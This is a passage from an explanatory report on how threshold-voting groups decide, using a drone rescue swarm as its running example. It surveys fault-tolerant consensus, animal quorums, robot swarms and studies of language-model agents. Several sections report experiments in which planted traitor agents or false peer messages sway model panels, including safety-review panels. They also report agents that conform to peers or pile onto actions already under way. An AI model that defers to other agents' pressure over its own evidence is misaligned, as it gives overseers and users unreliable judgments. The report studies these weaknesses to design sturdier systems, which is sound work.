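A group of seven drones can therefore tolerate two faulty ones if it uses a quorum of five. Suppose that two honest drones confirm "drop", three confirm "fly on", and the two faulty drones confirm "drop" to the first group and "fly on" to the second. "Drop" gets four confirmations and "fly on" gets five. If four were enough, both decisions would go through, but with a quorum of five only "fly on" does.

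Unforgeable signatures help only if the network is reliable. Lamport and colleagues show that with signed messages a group can tolerate any number of traitors, provided every message sent arrives and members notice when one is missing. Castro and Liskov also use signatures but still need 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* faulty ones, because on their network a silent member may only be slow.

The five confirmations are separate from the threshold for dropping the raft. The drones could still act on four yes votes if five of them confirmed the same list of votes. This guarantees that the honest drones reach the same decision, even if it is wrong. If two faulty drones always vote yes, two false reports from the five honest drones are enough for a drop. The group then wastes the raft at 37% of empty spots instead of 7%.

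Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from causing a "bad plan", but they did not try to define one. They argued that traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice is bad. That argument doesn't hold for the raft, because two yes votes and three no votes from honest drones are nearly an even split but are five times as likely over empty water as over a person. At a cost ratio of 1, dropping the raft in that case would be a mistake, and two faulty drones could cause it.

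The guarantee also depends on members failing independently. Castro and Liskov recommend giving each machine different software, a different password and a different administrator. If all seven drones run the same program, one bug could make all of them faulty at once.

### Whether language models reach agreement

These guarantees apply to programs that follow an exact protocol, whereas language models usually reach agreement by discussion. Two studies from 2026 tested language models on a simple task in which every agent had to agree on the same whole number between 0 and 50, and no agent had a stake in which number was chosen.

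Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, ran groups of 4, 8 or 16 copies of a Qwen3 model. In each round, the agents proposed numbers, gave reasons and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds voted to stop or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the agents ended with the same number and one of them had started with it. Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Groups using the model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and those using the one with 8 billion in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Merely mentioning possible traitors in the prompt cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

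Adding one to four real traitors to eight honest agents reduced success further. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely stopped with a wrong result. In a group of drones, running out of time would mean a missed trigger.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, combined 15 honest copies of a three-billion-parameter Llama model with varying numbers of traitors. The 3*f* + 1 rule allows agreement with up to seven traitors. With only two, groups agreed in 0% to 80% of trials, depending on the settings, each of which was tested ten times. The researchers then had ordinary code remove the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them, and agreement rose to about 100%. The filtering worked even when the code allowed for six traitors and there were none.

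The traitors were easy to filter out because their instructions told them to push towards the ends of the range. Anand and Pappas note that a traitor who proposed numbers within the honest range could evade the filter. The method also doesn't help with yes-or-no votes, because removing the two highest and two lowest of seven such votes never changes which side has the majority.

Other designs change how the agents choose an answer. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, points out that a group with a leader has to start again each time the leader turns out to be malicious, which causes long delays when every round requires slow model calls. In Jo's alternative, several evaluators score the answers independently. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) proposes that each agent rate the answers it receives and filter them before revising its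 own.

A group doesn't need a language model to count votes, though stronger models may well agree more reliably than these small ones. Castro and Liskov's protocol requires every member to produce the same result from the same input. Models that choose their words partly at random don't meet this requirement. It is safer to let each model vote and have conventional software exchange and count the votes.

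### Lost and late votes

Lost messages affect the trigger even when every drone is honest. Suppose the carrier never receives a fifth of its teammates' votes and treats each missing vote as a no. With a threshold of four, it finds 82% of people instead of 97% and wastes the raft at 3.7% of empty spots instead of 7.1%. If the carrier instead uses the share of yes votes among those it has received, it might act on a single yes because no other votes arrived. The five-message minimum in the Kilobot simulations guards against this.

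Late votes can split the group. If the fourth yes reaches three drones before the deadline and the others after it, the drones make different decisions although none of them is faulty. A late vote about one spot could also count towards the next spot, and a vote that a radio sends twice could count twice. The drones can prevent both counting errors by labelling each vote with the sender, the spot and the round.

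The drones can't tell from the labels how long to wait. As Castro and Liskov explain, if messages can take arbitrarily long, no protocol can guarantee both that members never reach conflicting decisions and that they always reach a decision. Their protocol never allows a conflict but may stall until the network recovers. This suits sending a raft, since nobody can recall it, although a long stall could be fatal for someone in the water.

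The drones also need a default for when the necessary messages don't arrive. In "The Byzantine Generals Problem" by Lamport and colleagues, generals who receive no order retreat. The equivalent for the drones is to fly on, so a radio failure can leave someone behind. A coordinator's command to stop can also be lost or arrive late.

### What a log must record

Without an official tally, anyone who investigates a wrong drop has to reconstruct the carrier's tally at the moment of release. The carrier's log should contain:

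- its own vote and every vote it received, with the sender's identity and signature, the spot, the round, and the times of observation and arrival
- the weights, threshold and minimum number of votes in force, as well as the gain and leak if old votes faded
- each vote it dropped from the buffer, and when
- the time of the trigger and any confirmations from other drones

Investigators also need the other drones' logs to find votes that never reached the carrier. Signed copies of votes can prove that a drone sent different votes to different teammates. Anonymous messages save memory, but investigators can't use them to prove this because four yes messages could have come from four drones or from one.

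The log also has to survive. Members of Castro and Liskov's system keep signed messages until they can prove that at least *f* + 1 honest members have carried out the request. The carrier could send its log to three other drones before the release, so that an honest drone has a copy even if two of the three are faulty.

A full log also lets investigators test other rules. Parker recorded the encounters among 15 simulated robots, replayed them with different buffer lengths, and found that longer buffers gave slower but steadier estimates. Investigators could replay the votes on the raft with a threshold of five, or without a message that arrived late, to see whether the carrier would still have released it. The replay is reliable only if the drones would have voted the same way under the other rule, and they might not if they react to one another's votes.

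## Votes that respond to other votes

Drones with the same camera can make the same mistakes without communicating. Mistakes can also spread when drones receive one another's votes, even if their cameras are completely different.

Suppose the seven drones vote one after another, and each adds the votes it has heard to its own signal. A yes counts as +1.16 and a no as −1.32, the log-likelihood weights from the single count. At a cost ratio of 1, a drone votes yes if its total is above zero. If the first drone votes no, the total is −1.32. A second drone that detects a person adds only 1.16, so it also votes no, and so does every drone after it. If the first two drones vote yes, a third drone that detects nobody still has a total of +1.00, so it votes yes, and so does every drone after it.

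With a threshold of four, this group finds 76% of people, compared with 97% if the drones vote independently. It also wastes the raft at 7.8% of empty spots instead of 7.1%. All seven drones vote yes at one empty spot in 16, compared with one in 16,384 if they vote independently. Each drone makes the best use of what it knows, but once it follows the others, they can no longer tell from its vote what it saw.

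### The quorum response

In a quorum response, the chance that an animal joins in rises steeply once enough others have committed. Ward, Krause and Sumpter (2012), in *Quorum Decision-Making in Foraging Fish Shoals*, found this pattern in sticklebacks, small fish that followed one another to a food patch and later away from it. Biologists often describe the response with this function:

probability of joining = xᵐ ÷ (xᵐ + Tᵐ)

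Here *x* is the number of others already committed, *T* is the number at which the probability reaches one half, and *m* sets the steepness. *Parasite-infected sticklebacks increase the risk-taking behaviour of uninfected group members* counts a response as a quorum response only if *m* is at least 2. The table shows the probability that a drone joins when *T* = 3.

| Yes votes already cast | Chance of joining if m = 2 | Chance of joining if m = 8 |
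|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 31% | 4% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 64% | 91% |
| 5 | 74% | 98% |
| 6 | 80% | 99.6% |

Suppose one drone mistakes a chimney for a person, and each of its six teammates decides once whether to join. At least one joins 47% of the time with *m* = 2, but only about once in 1,100 cases with *m* = 8. The steeper response (*m* = 8) also completes a decision more reliably. If four of the seven drones have already voted yes, the other three all join 75% of the time with *m* = 8, but only 26% of the time with *m* = 2.

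In *Quorum responses and consensus decision making*, Sumpter and Pratt (2009) argue that such steep responses let a group settle on the best option together and adjust the balance between speed and accuracy. A lower *T* makes the group faster, but fewer members judge the option before the rest follow.

When an ant colony moves to a new nest, only a third of its workers ever recruit others, according to *Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective decision-making during colony emigration*. Once the recruiters detect a quorum at the new site, they carry the passive majority there. The carried ants add no judgement of their own, so the quality of the decision depends on the few that inspected the site before the quorum was detected. *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds* likewise attributes the accuracy of quorum responses to several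 individuals separately finding an option suitable. The drones could copy this by voting only on their own signals until three have voted yes, and only then following one another.

### One changed threshold

The function gives every member the same *T*, but members may differ in how many others must act before they do. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, a third will join once two are, and so on up to someone who needs 99 others. The first person starts, which leads the second to join, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

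If someone who needs two other rioters replaces the person who needs one, the first person still starts, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51.

The same thing can happen with seven drones if the first needs no earlier yes votes, the second needs one, and so on up to six. The first drone's yes then leads all the others to vote yes. If a software update makes the second drone wait for two yes votes instead of one, the tally stops at one. Raising the last drone's threshold from six to seven would only reduce the tally from seven to six. A designer therefore needs to know each drone's threshold as well as the average, and this makes the group's action harder to forecast.

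### Copying and cross-inhibition

Suppose the drones have to choose between two roofs for their one raft. The simplest way for opinions to spread is by *copying*, in which a drone adopts the opinion of one random teammate. Under *cross-inhibition*, a drone that hears a conflicting opinion becomes undecided, and only undecided drones adopt the opinions they hear. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* (Reina, Bose and colleagues, 2018) explains that honeybees do something similar. A scout that dances for one nest site may receive stop signals from scouts committed to another, and after several signals it becomes uncommitted.

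Zakir, Carletti and colleagues compare the two rules in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*. Under both, robots broadcast a better option more often, so it tends to spread. The researchers studied three things that can interfere:

- stubborn robots that keep broadcasting one opinion and ignore replies
- attackers who alter messages on the way
- robots that occasionally ignore their teammates and adopt whichever option they observe themselves

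Their equations treat all three alike. With probability η, a robot updates its opinion from outside information instead of from a representative teammate. Five stubborn robots in a swarm of 100 therefore have the same effect as altering 5% of messages in their favour. For copying, the share *a* of robots that favour option A changes at the rate

(1 − η) × a × b × (quality of A − quality of B) + η × (b × s − a × (1 − s))

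where *b* is the share that favours B and *s* is the share of outside information that supports A. The first term moves the swarm towards the better option. If the two options are nearly equal, this term is tiny, and a little outside information can outweigh it.

Solving the basic equations for both rules shows how much. In the table, B is 8% worse than A and outside information accounts for 5% of updates, except in the first row. Copying starts from an even split.

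| Outside information | Favour A under copying | Favour A under cross-inhibition, starting evenly split | Favour A under cross-inhibition, starting with nearly all for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Half supports each option | 77% | 97% | 97% |
| All supports B | 34% | 0% | 94% |

Cross-inhibition produces a clear majority in every case, but that majority can favor the wrong roof. The last row shows that the starting point can decide which roof wins. Copying is more likely to leave the group divided.

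Simulations of 100 robots showed the same pattern. The robots had to pick the more common of two floor colours, one of which was 8% rarer than the other. Copying produced a stable majority only if private observation made up no more than about 5% of updates. Cross-inhibition still produced a stable majority at up to about 17%, or up to about 40% in a version where a conflicting observation only makes a robot undecided. Some private observation made cross-inhibition more accurate by removing the stable majority for the worse option, but too much weakened the majority for the better one.

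Cross-inhibition was also generally faster, and larger swarms using it were more accurate because chance had less effect. Seven drones are a very small swarm, so a chance event early on could easily commit them to the wrong roof.

Zakir and colleagues also ran 24 experiments with 50 Kilobots, the small robots that Oddi and colleagues simulated. They tested both rules with two differences in quality and two levels of bias in private observation, and ran each combination three times. Half the robots started with each opinion. A run ended when 70% had agreed for one minute or after 20 minutes, whichever came first. The outcomes followed the trends in the models and simulations, but three runs per combination are too few to estimate how often either rule fails.

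The real robots were tested only with private observation. The results for stubborn robots and altered messages come from the equations, and the researchers warn that treating all three alike may hide differences in small or spatially structured swarms. For example, a stubborn drone that hovers beside the same two teammates would affect them far more than it affects the others.

Copying has a further drawback when a threshold triggers the action. With some outside information, the simulated swarms stayed near an even split, and chance occasionally pushed the majority past the 75% quorum. These brief majorities usually favoured the better option, which made copying look accurate. But if the drones release the raft then, they can't undo the release when the majority dissolves a minute later. The researchers still see a use for copying when robots report to a human operator, because the operator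 can tell from a majority that is slim or slow to form that the choice is difficult.

### Listening to more neighbours

A robot can also poll several neighbours and adopt the majority opinion, counting its own. This increases whatever lead exists. Suppose 60% of robots favour the better site and each robot hears a random sample. If each robot simply copies one neighbour, the share is still 60% on average after one round. If each adopts the majority among five opinions, the share rises to 68%, and with nine opinions it rises to 73%. A lead that arose by chance grows just as quickly, so faster agreement comes with more mistakes.

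Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo (2015), in *Efficient Decision-Making in a Self-Organizing Robot Swarm*, tested a majority rule with 100 Kilobots. The robots had to choose between two sites, one twice as good as the other, and half initially favoured each site. Each robot visited the site it favoured, measured its quality, then returned and broadcast its opinion for a time proportional to that quality. Before leaving again, it collected its neighbours' opinions for three seconds and adopted the majority view.

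The researchers let robots count at most four neighbours in ten runs and at most 24 in another ten. The opinion groups averaged 4.4 and 8.6 members, including the robot itself. The swarm took about 70 minutes to exceed 90% agreement with the smaller groups and about 60 minutes with the larger ones. In their longer analysis of the experiments, *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots*, Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues (2016) give 95% confidence intervals of 66 to 80 minutes for the smaller groups and 55 to 69 minutes for the larger ones.

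Every run ended with a large majority for the better site, so the experiments measured only the gain in speed. The better site was twice as good as its rival, which probably made the task too easy for twenty runs to reveal a loss of accuracy. That loss appears in the mathematical models, which also show that majority polling is faster and less accurate than copying.

### Language models under social pressure

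People sometimes give an answer they can see is wrong because everyone else has given it. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), participants in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments did so in about 32% of the critical trials. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested also conformed. The effect was strong when the peers' answer was close to the model's own and negligible when it was far from it. Ten peers were often no more persuasive than five.

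Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one model make the final decision after reading five peers' answers and reasons. They secretly instructed between zero and five of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. Most of the six models tested withstood one or two such peers, but their accuracy collapsed once there were three. With five, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10%. Accuracy also fell further when the opposing peers made longer arguments or were more capable.

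This resembles a quorum response with *T* near three. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, also found that a model's chance of changing its answer typically follows an S-shaped curve. But the steepness varies. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026), a single wrong peer raised the share of models that switched from a correct "safe" verdict by about twelve percentage points, and the share climbed gradually to 96% with six wrong peers. A model that responds this gradually offers little protection against the first false report.

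Hu and Qu also measured how this affects a vote. Six open-weight models judged whether content was unsafe, and the panel flagged an item if at least four voted to. Before the final vote, every model saw the same message listing the opinions of six simulated peers. The table shows how often the models flagged harmless items.

| What the models saw before voting | Average model | Panel of six |
|---|---|---|
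| No message | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers who wrongly said "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

The panel made fewer false alarms than its average member without the false message, but more with it. The message raised the members' false-positive rate to 87.5%, above the panel's quorum of 67%, so an error that was frequent among members became certain for the panel. The equivalent for the drones would be if, before voting, all seven received a false radio report that six others had seen a person.

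The models followed pressure towards "unsafe" 75% of the time and pressure towards "safe" only 17% of the time, so the number of harmful items the panel missed hardly rose. Among four OpenAI models tested separately, GPT-4.1 mini mostly resisted the false message and GPT-4o mini mostly followed it. Telling one susceptible model to think independently reversed only 44% of its changed verdicts. Withholding the message until the models have voted would be more reliable, which is why Hu and Qu suggest giving reviewers independent contexts.

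*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that over 90% of the 533 agents active on a shared message board at OpenAI in July 2026 quickly joined an action already under way. This happened outside the laboratory, and the agents held no vote.

### Groups that stay where others pushed them

Conformity can keep a group in a position that its members would not choose from an even start. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In the group simulations, typically with 50 copies of one model, they picked one agent at a time, told it what all the others supported, and asked for its opinion. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. For almost all models and opinions, the answers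 fitted the same S-shaped curve:

probability of choosing A = ½ × (1 + tanh[β × (lead + bias)])

The lead is A's share of support minus B's, the bias is the model's own leaning towards A, and β is the strength of conformity. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1.

For example, suppose 40 of 50 agents support B, so A's lead is −0.6. With β = 1.5 and the model's bias towards A at 0.1, an agent chooses B 82% of the time. This is more than B's current 80% share, so B's majority sustains itself. Raising the bias to 0.2 lowers the chance of choosing B to 77%, which is enough for the group to drift back towards A.

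Gemma 3 27B could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs. In one trial, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones that had settled on an opinion. The group switched to the opposite opinion and kept it after the stubborn agents left. On another topic, 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present. The paper warns about small numbers of manipulators, but 35 is a large number to add to a group of 50, and the number needed to change a group's opinion depends heavily on the model and the topic.

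### How large a committed minority must be

Researchers have measured such tipping points most closely for conventions, where agents gain by agreeing and there is no right choice. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used the *naming game*, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a name and score points if the names match. Each agent remembered its last five games. Groups of 24 language-model agents soon settled on one name, though nobody had told them to agree as a group.

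The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. The group settled into a mixture of names when the number of these agents was below a critical level, and everyone switched to the new name when it was above that level. It took a larger minority to overturn a name the group tended to prefer. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) report in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* that the critical share ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the language model, compared with 25% in experiments with people.

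Passaro and colleagues extended the game to 10,000 agents and restricted which agents could meet. They simulated moves using a model's recorded probabilities of choosing each name after every possible sequence of recent games, rather than querying the model for every move. They defined the critical share as the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs. The table gives median critical shares for committed agents in random positions.

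| Model | Preferred name, anyone can meet | Other name, anyone can meet | Preferred name, four fixed partners | Other name, four fixed partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 0.2% | 31% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 10% | 12% | 5% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 23% | 42% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 26% | 13% | 10% |

Limiting each agent to four partners usually made a convention easier to overturn, though not for Llama. It could also change which convention formed. GPT-4o agents choosing between "tall" and "short" settled on "tall" in at least 99.5% of runs when any agent could meet any other, but on "short" in at least 94.5% when each had four fixed partners.

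Position mattered even more in a network where about half of the agents had four or five partners and a few had up to 100. The median critical share was 35% when the committed agents had the fewest partners, 16% when they were placed at random, and 3% when they had the most partners. The best-connected agents took part in many more games, so each influenced far more of the population.

These percentages don't apply directly to the raft, because each drone can use its camera as well as its teammates' votes, and one of the possible decisions is right. One stubborn drone is also 14% of a group of seven. But position matters for the drones too. If smoke or buildings block direct radio contact and one drone relays most of the votes, a fault in that drone can affect nearly every teammate.

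## How far the group's action can be predicted

A coordinator who asks whether the drones are predictable may want to know what rule they follow, what they will do at the next roof, or how often they will be wrong over many roofs. The drones can be predictable in one of these senses but not another. Suppose the seven drones decide by majority, and a tarpaulin at the next roof gives each an even chance of voting yes. The coordinator knows the rule and could work out the group's action from the votes, but a forecast made before the votes arrive is no better than a coin toss. Over 1,000 such roofs, the coordinator can be about 95% sure that the group will act between 470 and 530 times.

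El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, found that in groups of language models, too, the rates of different outcomes were easier to predict than the outcome of a single run. They let 32 agents exchange messages for eight rounds about a maths problem or a political statement. Each group ran four times with the same agents, question and network, so only the random sampling of words differed. The runs often ended differently. An early majority might survive in one run and dissolve in another. Yet a fitted model reproduced how common each type of outcome was, with an average error of about three percentage points for maths and five for politics.

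### Near the threshold

A software update can change a group's behaviour far more than it changes any one member's. The table shows the effect under majority rule when agents vote independently and an update raises each agent's chance of voting yes by ten percentage points.

| Each agent's chance of voting yes | How often seven agents act | How often 101 agents act |
|---|---|---|
| 25% → 35% | 7% → 20% | almost never → 0.1% |
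| 45% → 55% | 39% → 61% | 16% → 84% |
| 70% → 80% | 87% → 97% | over 99.99% in both cases |

The large group is very steady when its members' chance of voting yes is far from one half, and very sensitive when it is close. For any k-of-n rule, the slope is

change in the group's chance of acting ÷ change in *p* = n × C(n − 1, k − 1) × pᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Everything after the first *n* is the probability that exactly *k* − 1 of the other agents vote yes, which makes the remaining agent pivotal. At *p* = 0.5, an agent is pivotal 31% of the time in a group of seven and 8% of the time in a group of 101. Each agent matters less in the larger group, but an update to shared software changes all the agents at once. If the update raises each agent's probability of voting yes by one percentage point, the group's chance of acting rises by about 7 × 0.31 = 2.2 points in the small group and 101 × 0.08 =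 8 points in the large one.

Tests of single agents can easily miss such a change. If an engineer shows the old version 100 images and the new version 100 different ones, a change from 45% to 55% will be statistically significant less than a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 390 images per version. Even an engineer who detects the change may think ten points is tolerable, although a group of 101 has gone from rarely acting to usually acting.

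Shared errors make the group less sensitive to updates. With a latent correlation of 0.6, the same update raises the group's chance of acting only from 44% to 56%, even with an unlimited number of agents. Shared errors also make the group less predictable at other values of *p*. At *p* = 0.25, a very large group of independent agents would almost never act, but a group with this correlation would still act 19% of the time.

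### When the past affects the outcome

With independent votes, the same conditions always give the same chance of acting. Feedback can produce two different outcomes under the same conditions, depending on what happened before. De Marzo and colleagues' S-shaped curve shows how. Imagine a large swarm of drones that keep revising their votes along that curve, with a conformity strength of 1.5. What their own cameras show takes the place of the language model's bias, and a positive value favours the action. The swarm settles where the curve reproduces the current lead of yes over no:

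lead = tanh[1.5 × (lead + evidence)]

When the evidence is between about −0.14 and +0.14, the equation has two stable solutions, one with most drones in favour and one with most against. The table shows the share of drones voting yes as the evidence slowly rises from −0.2 and as it slowly falls from +0.2.

| Evidence | Voting yes as evidence strengthens | Voting yes as evidence weakens |
|---|---|---|
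| −0.2 | 3% | 3% |
| −0.1 | 5% | 88% |
| 0 | 7% | 93% |
| +0.1 | 12% | 95% |
| +0.2 | 97% | 97% |

When the evidence is evenly balanced, either 7% or 93% of the drones vote yes, depending on the swarm's starting state. Forecasting the action therefore requires knowing the swarm's history as well as the voting rule and the current evidence.

Lowering support below the threshold may not undo the decision either. Suppose the swarm acts at 75% support, and the evidence has weakened to −0.1 while 88% still vote yes. If the coordinator persuades some drones to change their votes, support might fall to 70%, which is below the threshold, but the remaining supporters then win the others back and support returns to 88%. The majority collapses only if support falls below about 66%, the unstable balance point between the two stable states. In a group of seven, chance can also push support past that point,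 so the table describes small groups only roughly.

*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* maps stable and unstable states of this kind for robot swarms. The basic equations matched the simulated robots' behavior only roughly, but they matched it closely once they included the time robots spend exploring and broadcasting.

Groups of language models can also have two stable states. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated the naming game with two possible words in groups of different sizes. For some combinations of model and words, agreement on either word was stable, and the starting point determined which word the group chose. In small groups, early chance events had a large effect. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two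 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and words.

A large group's action can be highly predictable from tests of the full group but not from tests of its members alone. Single agents running four different models had nearly identical leanings between "her" and "his", but groups using two of the models settled on "her" and groups using the other two settled on "his". Tests of small groups can also mislead. For another pair of words, groups of Llama agents reversed the single agents' preference only when they had at least six members.

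### Forecasting a group from its members

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times and so measure how it responds to others far more precisely than they could with a person. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, used such measurements to forecast how posts spread through simulated networks of 1,000 agents. Each agent saw a post and the number of its contacts who had shared it, then decided whether to share it too. If it declined, it decided again whenever more of its contacts shared the post.

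The researchers first measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares when *m* of its *k* contacts have done so. They collected 200 answers for each combination, or about two million per post. Because agents can decide more than once, the probability that an agent has shared by the time *m* contacts have is

1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

An agent with a 10% chance of sharing a post on each occasion has a 34% chance of sharing it at least once in four occasions. When Baumann and Starnini put the measured probabilities into a standard theory of cascades, the theory closely predicted how far posts spread in the full simulations. It also predicted how many initial sharers a post needed to spread widely.

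The forecast failed when it left out how many contacts each agent had. Agents shared at most 1% of the time when 2 of their 10 contacts had shared, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. On networks with a few very well-connected agents, a forecast that used one average response for all agents was off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points in predicting the final proportion of agents that shared. An engineer would likewise have to measure how each drone votes after hearing yes from two of three teammates, and from two of six.

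Small errors in the measurements also matter more near the tipping point. If each additional sharer leads to *G* further sharers on average, the total effect is 1 + G + G² + …, or 1 ÷ (1 − G). A small error doubles when G = 0.5 and grows tenfold when G = 0.9.

Baumann and Starnini say they expected a close match because their agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. They tested one model and four posts. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about what to measure than about how predictable agents with memories and long conversations will be.

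El and colleagues tested a harder case, in which agents exchanged written reasons. Their model predicts an agent's next opinion from its persona, the question and the opinions of the agents connected to it. On their accuracy measure, guessing scores about 50%. The model scored 75% to 86% when predicting the next round, but only 61% to 77% when predicting all eight rounds from the initial opinions. In a mixed group of 64 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored 80% to 82% for the next round and 67% to 70% for all rounds.

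Long forecasts are harder because the model has to build on its own earlier predictions. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) reanalysed 9,455 of these group histories and ran new experiments. Including neighbours' opinions improved predictions of individual agents in all 16 settings, but the improvement in the group forecast depended on how different the test conditions were. In one of the new experiments, a simple two-state model fitted to the first three rounds beat a more detailed model of the network.

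Small errors in predicting individual votes can add up to a large error in predicting the group's action. Suppose a model gives each of 32 agents a 52% chance of voting yes in each of eight rounds, when the true chance is 50%. Under the standard mathematical bound that Itkin cites, the forecast probability of a group outcome could then be wrong by up to 32 percentage points. The actual error may be much smaller, but showing that requires testing the group forecast itself.

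### Proving what a rule does

The best argument that threshold groups are predictable is that anyone can inspect a fixed rule, simulate it and sometimes prove how it behaves. One method of proof is *model checking*, in which a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach. Probabilistic model checking also calculates how likely each outcome is.

*A refined mean field approximation of synchronous discrete-time population models* (2018) analyses a swarm rule in which three random members meet and all adopt the majority opinion among them. This repeats until the whole swarm agrees. For seven drones, only the number of yes votes matters, so a program needs to examine eight states instead of the 128 possible combinations of votes. The drones end up unanimously in favour 11 times out of 16 if they start with four yes votes, and 5 times out of 16 if they start with three.

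Any single outcome is therefore uncertain, but the group's error rates can be calculated exactly. With their usual individual error rates, the drones using this rule find 92% of people and waste the raft at 12.5% of empty spots. Counting the original votes once instead raises the first figure to 97% and lowers the second to 7%.

Counting states in this way works only if the members are interchangeable. The number of states grows rapidly once a model includes each robot's position and controller. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites experiments in which model checking was feasible only for fewer than four robots when the models were close to the real controllers. Other methods don't require a fixed group size. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) presents one that can check, for any number of agents, that two of them will never be in a restricted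 area together.

*Population Protocols* (Esparza, 2021) surveys proofs about very simple agents that meet in random pairs to decide, for example, whether enough of them support an action. Esparza reports that the first design for the rules these agents follow is hardly ever correct. An algorithm can always determine whether a design is correct for every group size, though in the general case it may take impossibly long. Esparza's team built Peregrine, a tool that automatically proves many practical designs correct.

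A proof that a counting rule works may not cover cases where agents fail. *The Black Ninjas and the Sniper* (Lossin, Czerner and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard rule that works as long as no agent fails. In a version for the drones, each drone that votes yes starts with one token. When two drones meet, one gives its tokens to the other, and a drone that collects four announces that the group has reached the threshold. Suppose six drones vote yes and two of them come to hold three tokens each. If one of those two crashes before they meet, only three tokens remain, and the group never acts, although five yes voters are still flying. In the paper's example, the threshold is 64, and losing one of 126 agents can prevent the group from detecting that it has reached the threshold.

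Another rule avoids the problem. Each yes voter starts on level one, and when two drones on the same level meet, one of them moves up. A drone can reach level four only if at least four drones have voted yes. If some drones crash, one will still reach level four as long as four yes voters remain. Both rules are correct when no drones crash, so the designer can't use a proof that ignores crashes to choose between them.

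The software may also differ from the rule that was proved correct. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) warns that programmers often write the code by hand from the specification, with no guarantee that the two match.

### Outside the tested conditions

Sceptics argue that a swarm's behaviour emerges from interactions that nobody can infer from its members' programs, and that tests rarely resemble real use. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, agreed with Scharre that decentralised swarms are harder to predict. At the time, developers had tested most swarms only in simulations or under highly favourable laboratory conditions, and the few outdoor demonstrations had used simplified tasks. Researchers have since flown larger decentralised swarms outdoors, but tests still differ from real use.

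Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, compared predicted and actual behaviour for five robots that moved items around a mock cloakroom and had to keep clear of a fire exit. They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one and five with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They used the simulation data to build models for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. All the methods showed that the robots would break the rule, so an engineer would have known to fix the design. But the real robots spent an average of 73 seconds in the forbidden zone, against 46 in the detailed simulation. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for 44 seconds, against 11 in the simulation. With so few trials, some of the difference may be chance.

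An adversary makes average error rates less informative. In the token example, a random crash would rarely happen at exactly the wrong moment, but an attacker could wait for that moment. An attacker could also look for scenes that put the drones close to their threshold, where a small disturbance has the greatest effect.

The sceptics' objections are stronger against forecasts of behaviour than against knowledge of the rule. A designer can know a threshold rule exactly and can estimate its error rates under conditions like those tested. Forecasts of single cases are reliable only when the vote count is likely to be well above or below the threshold.

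### What a test report should contain

*AERoS* (2023), a process for assuring the safety of robot swarms, starts from safety requirements and test scenarios for the swarm's collective behaviour. Engineers enter each result in a log, which then supports a written safety argument. For a group that acts by threshold, the report should include:

- the rule, weights, threshold, group size and software version, with the assumptions behind any proof, including which failures it allows for
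- each agent's chance of voting yes in different conditions, and how that chance changes with the votes it has heard and the number of teammates it can hear
- the group's rates of false and missed triggers in each condition, at full size and after losing members, with the margins of error
- how often identical reruns end differently
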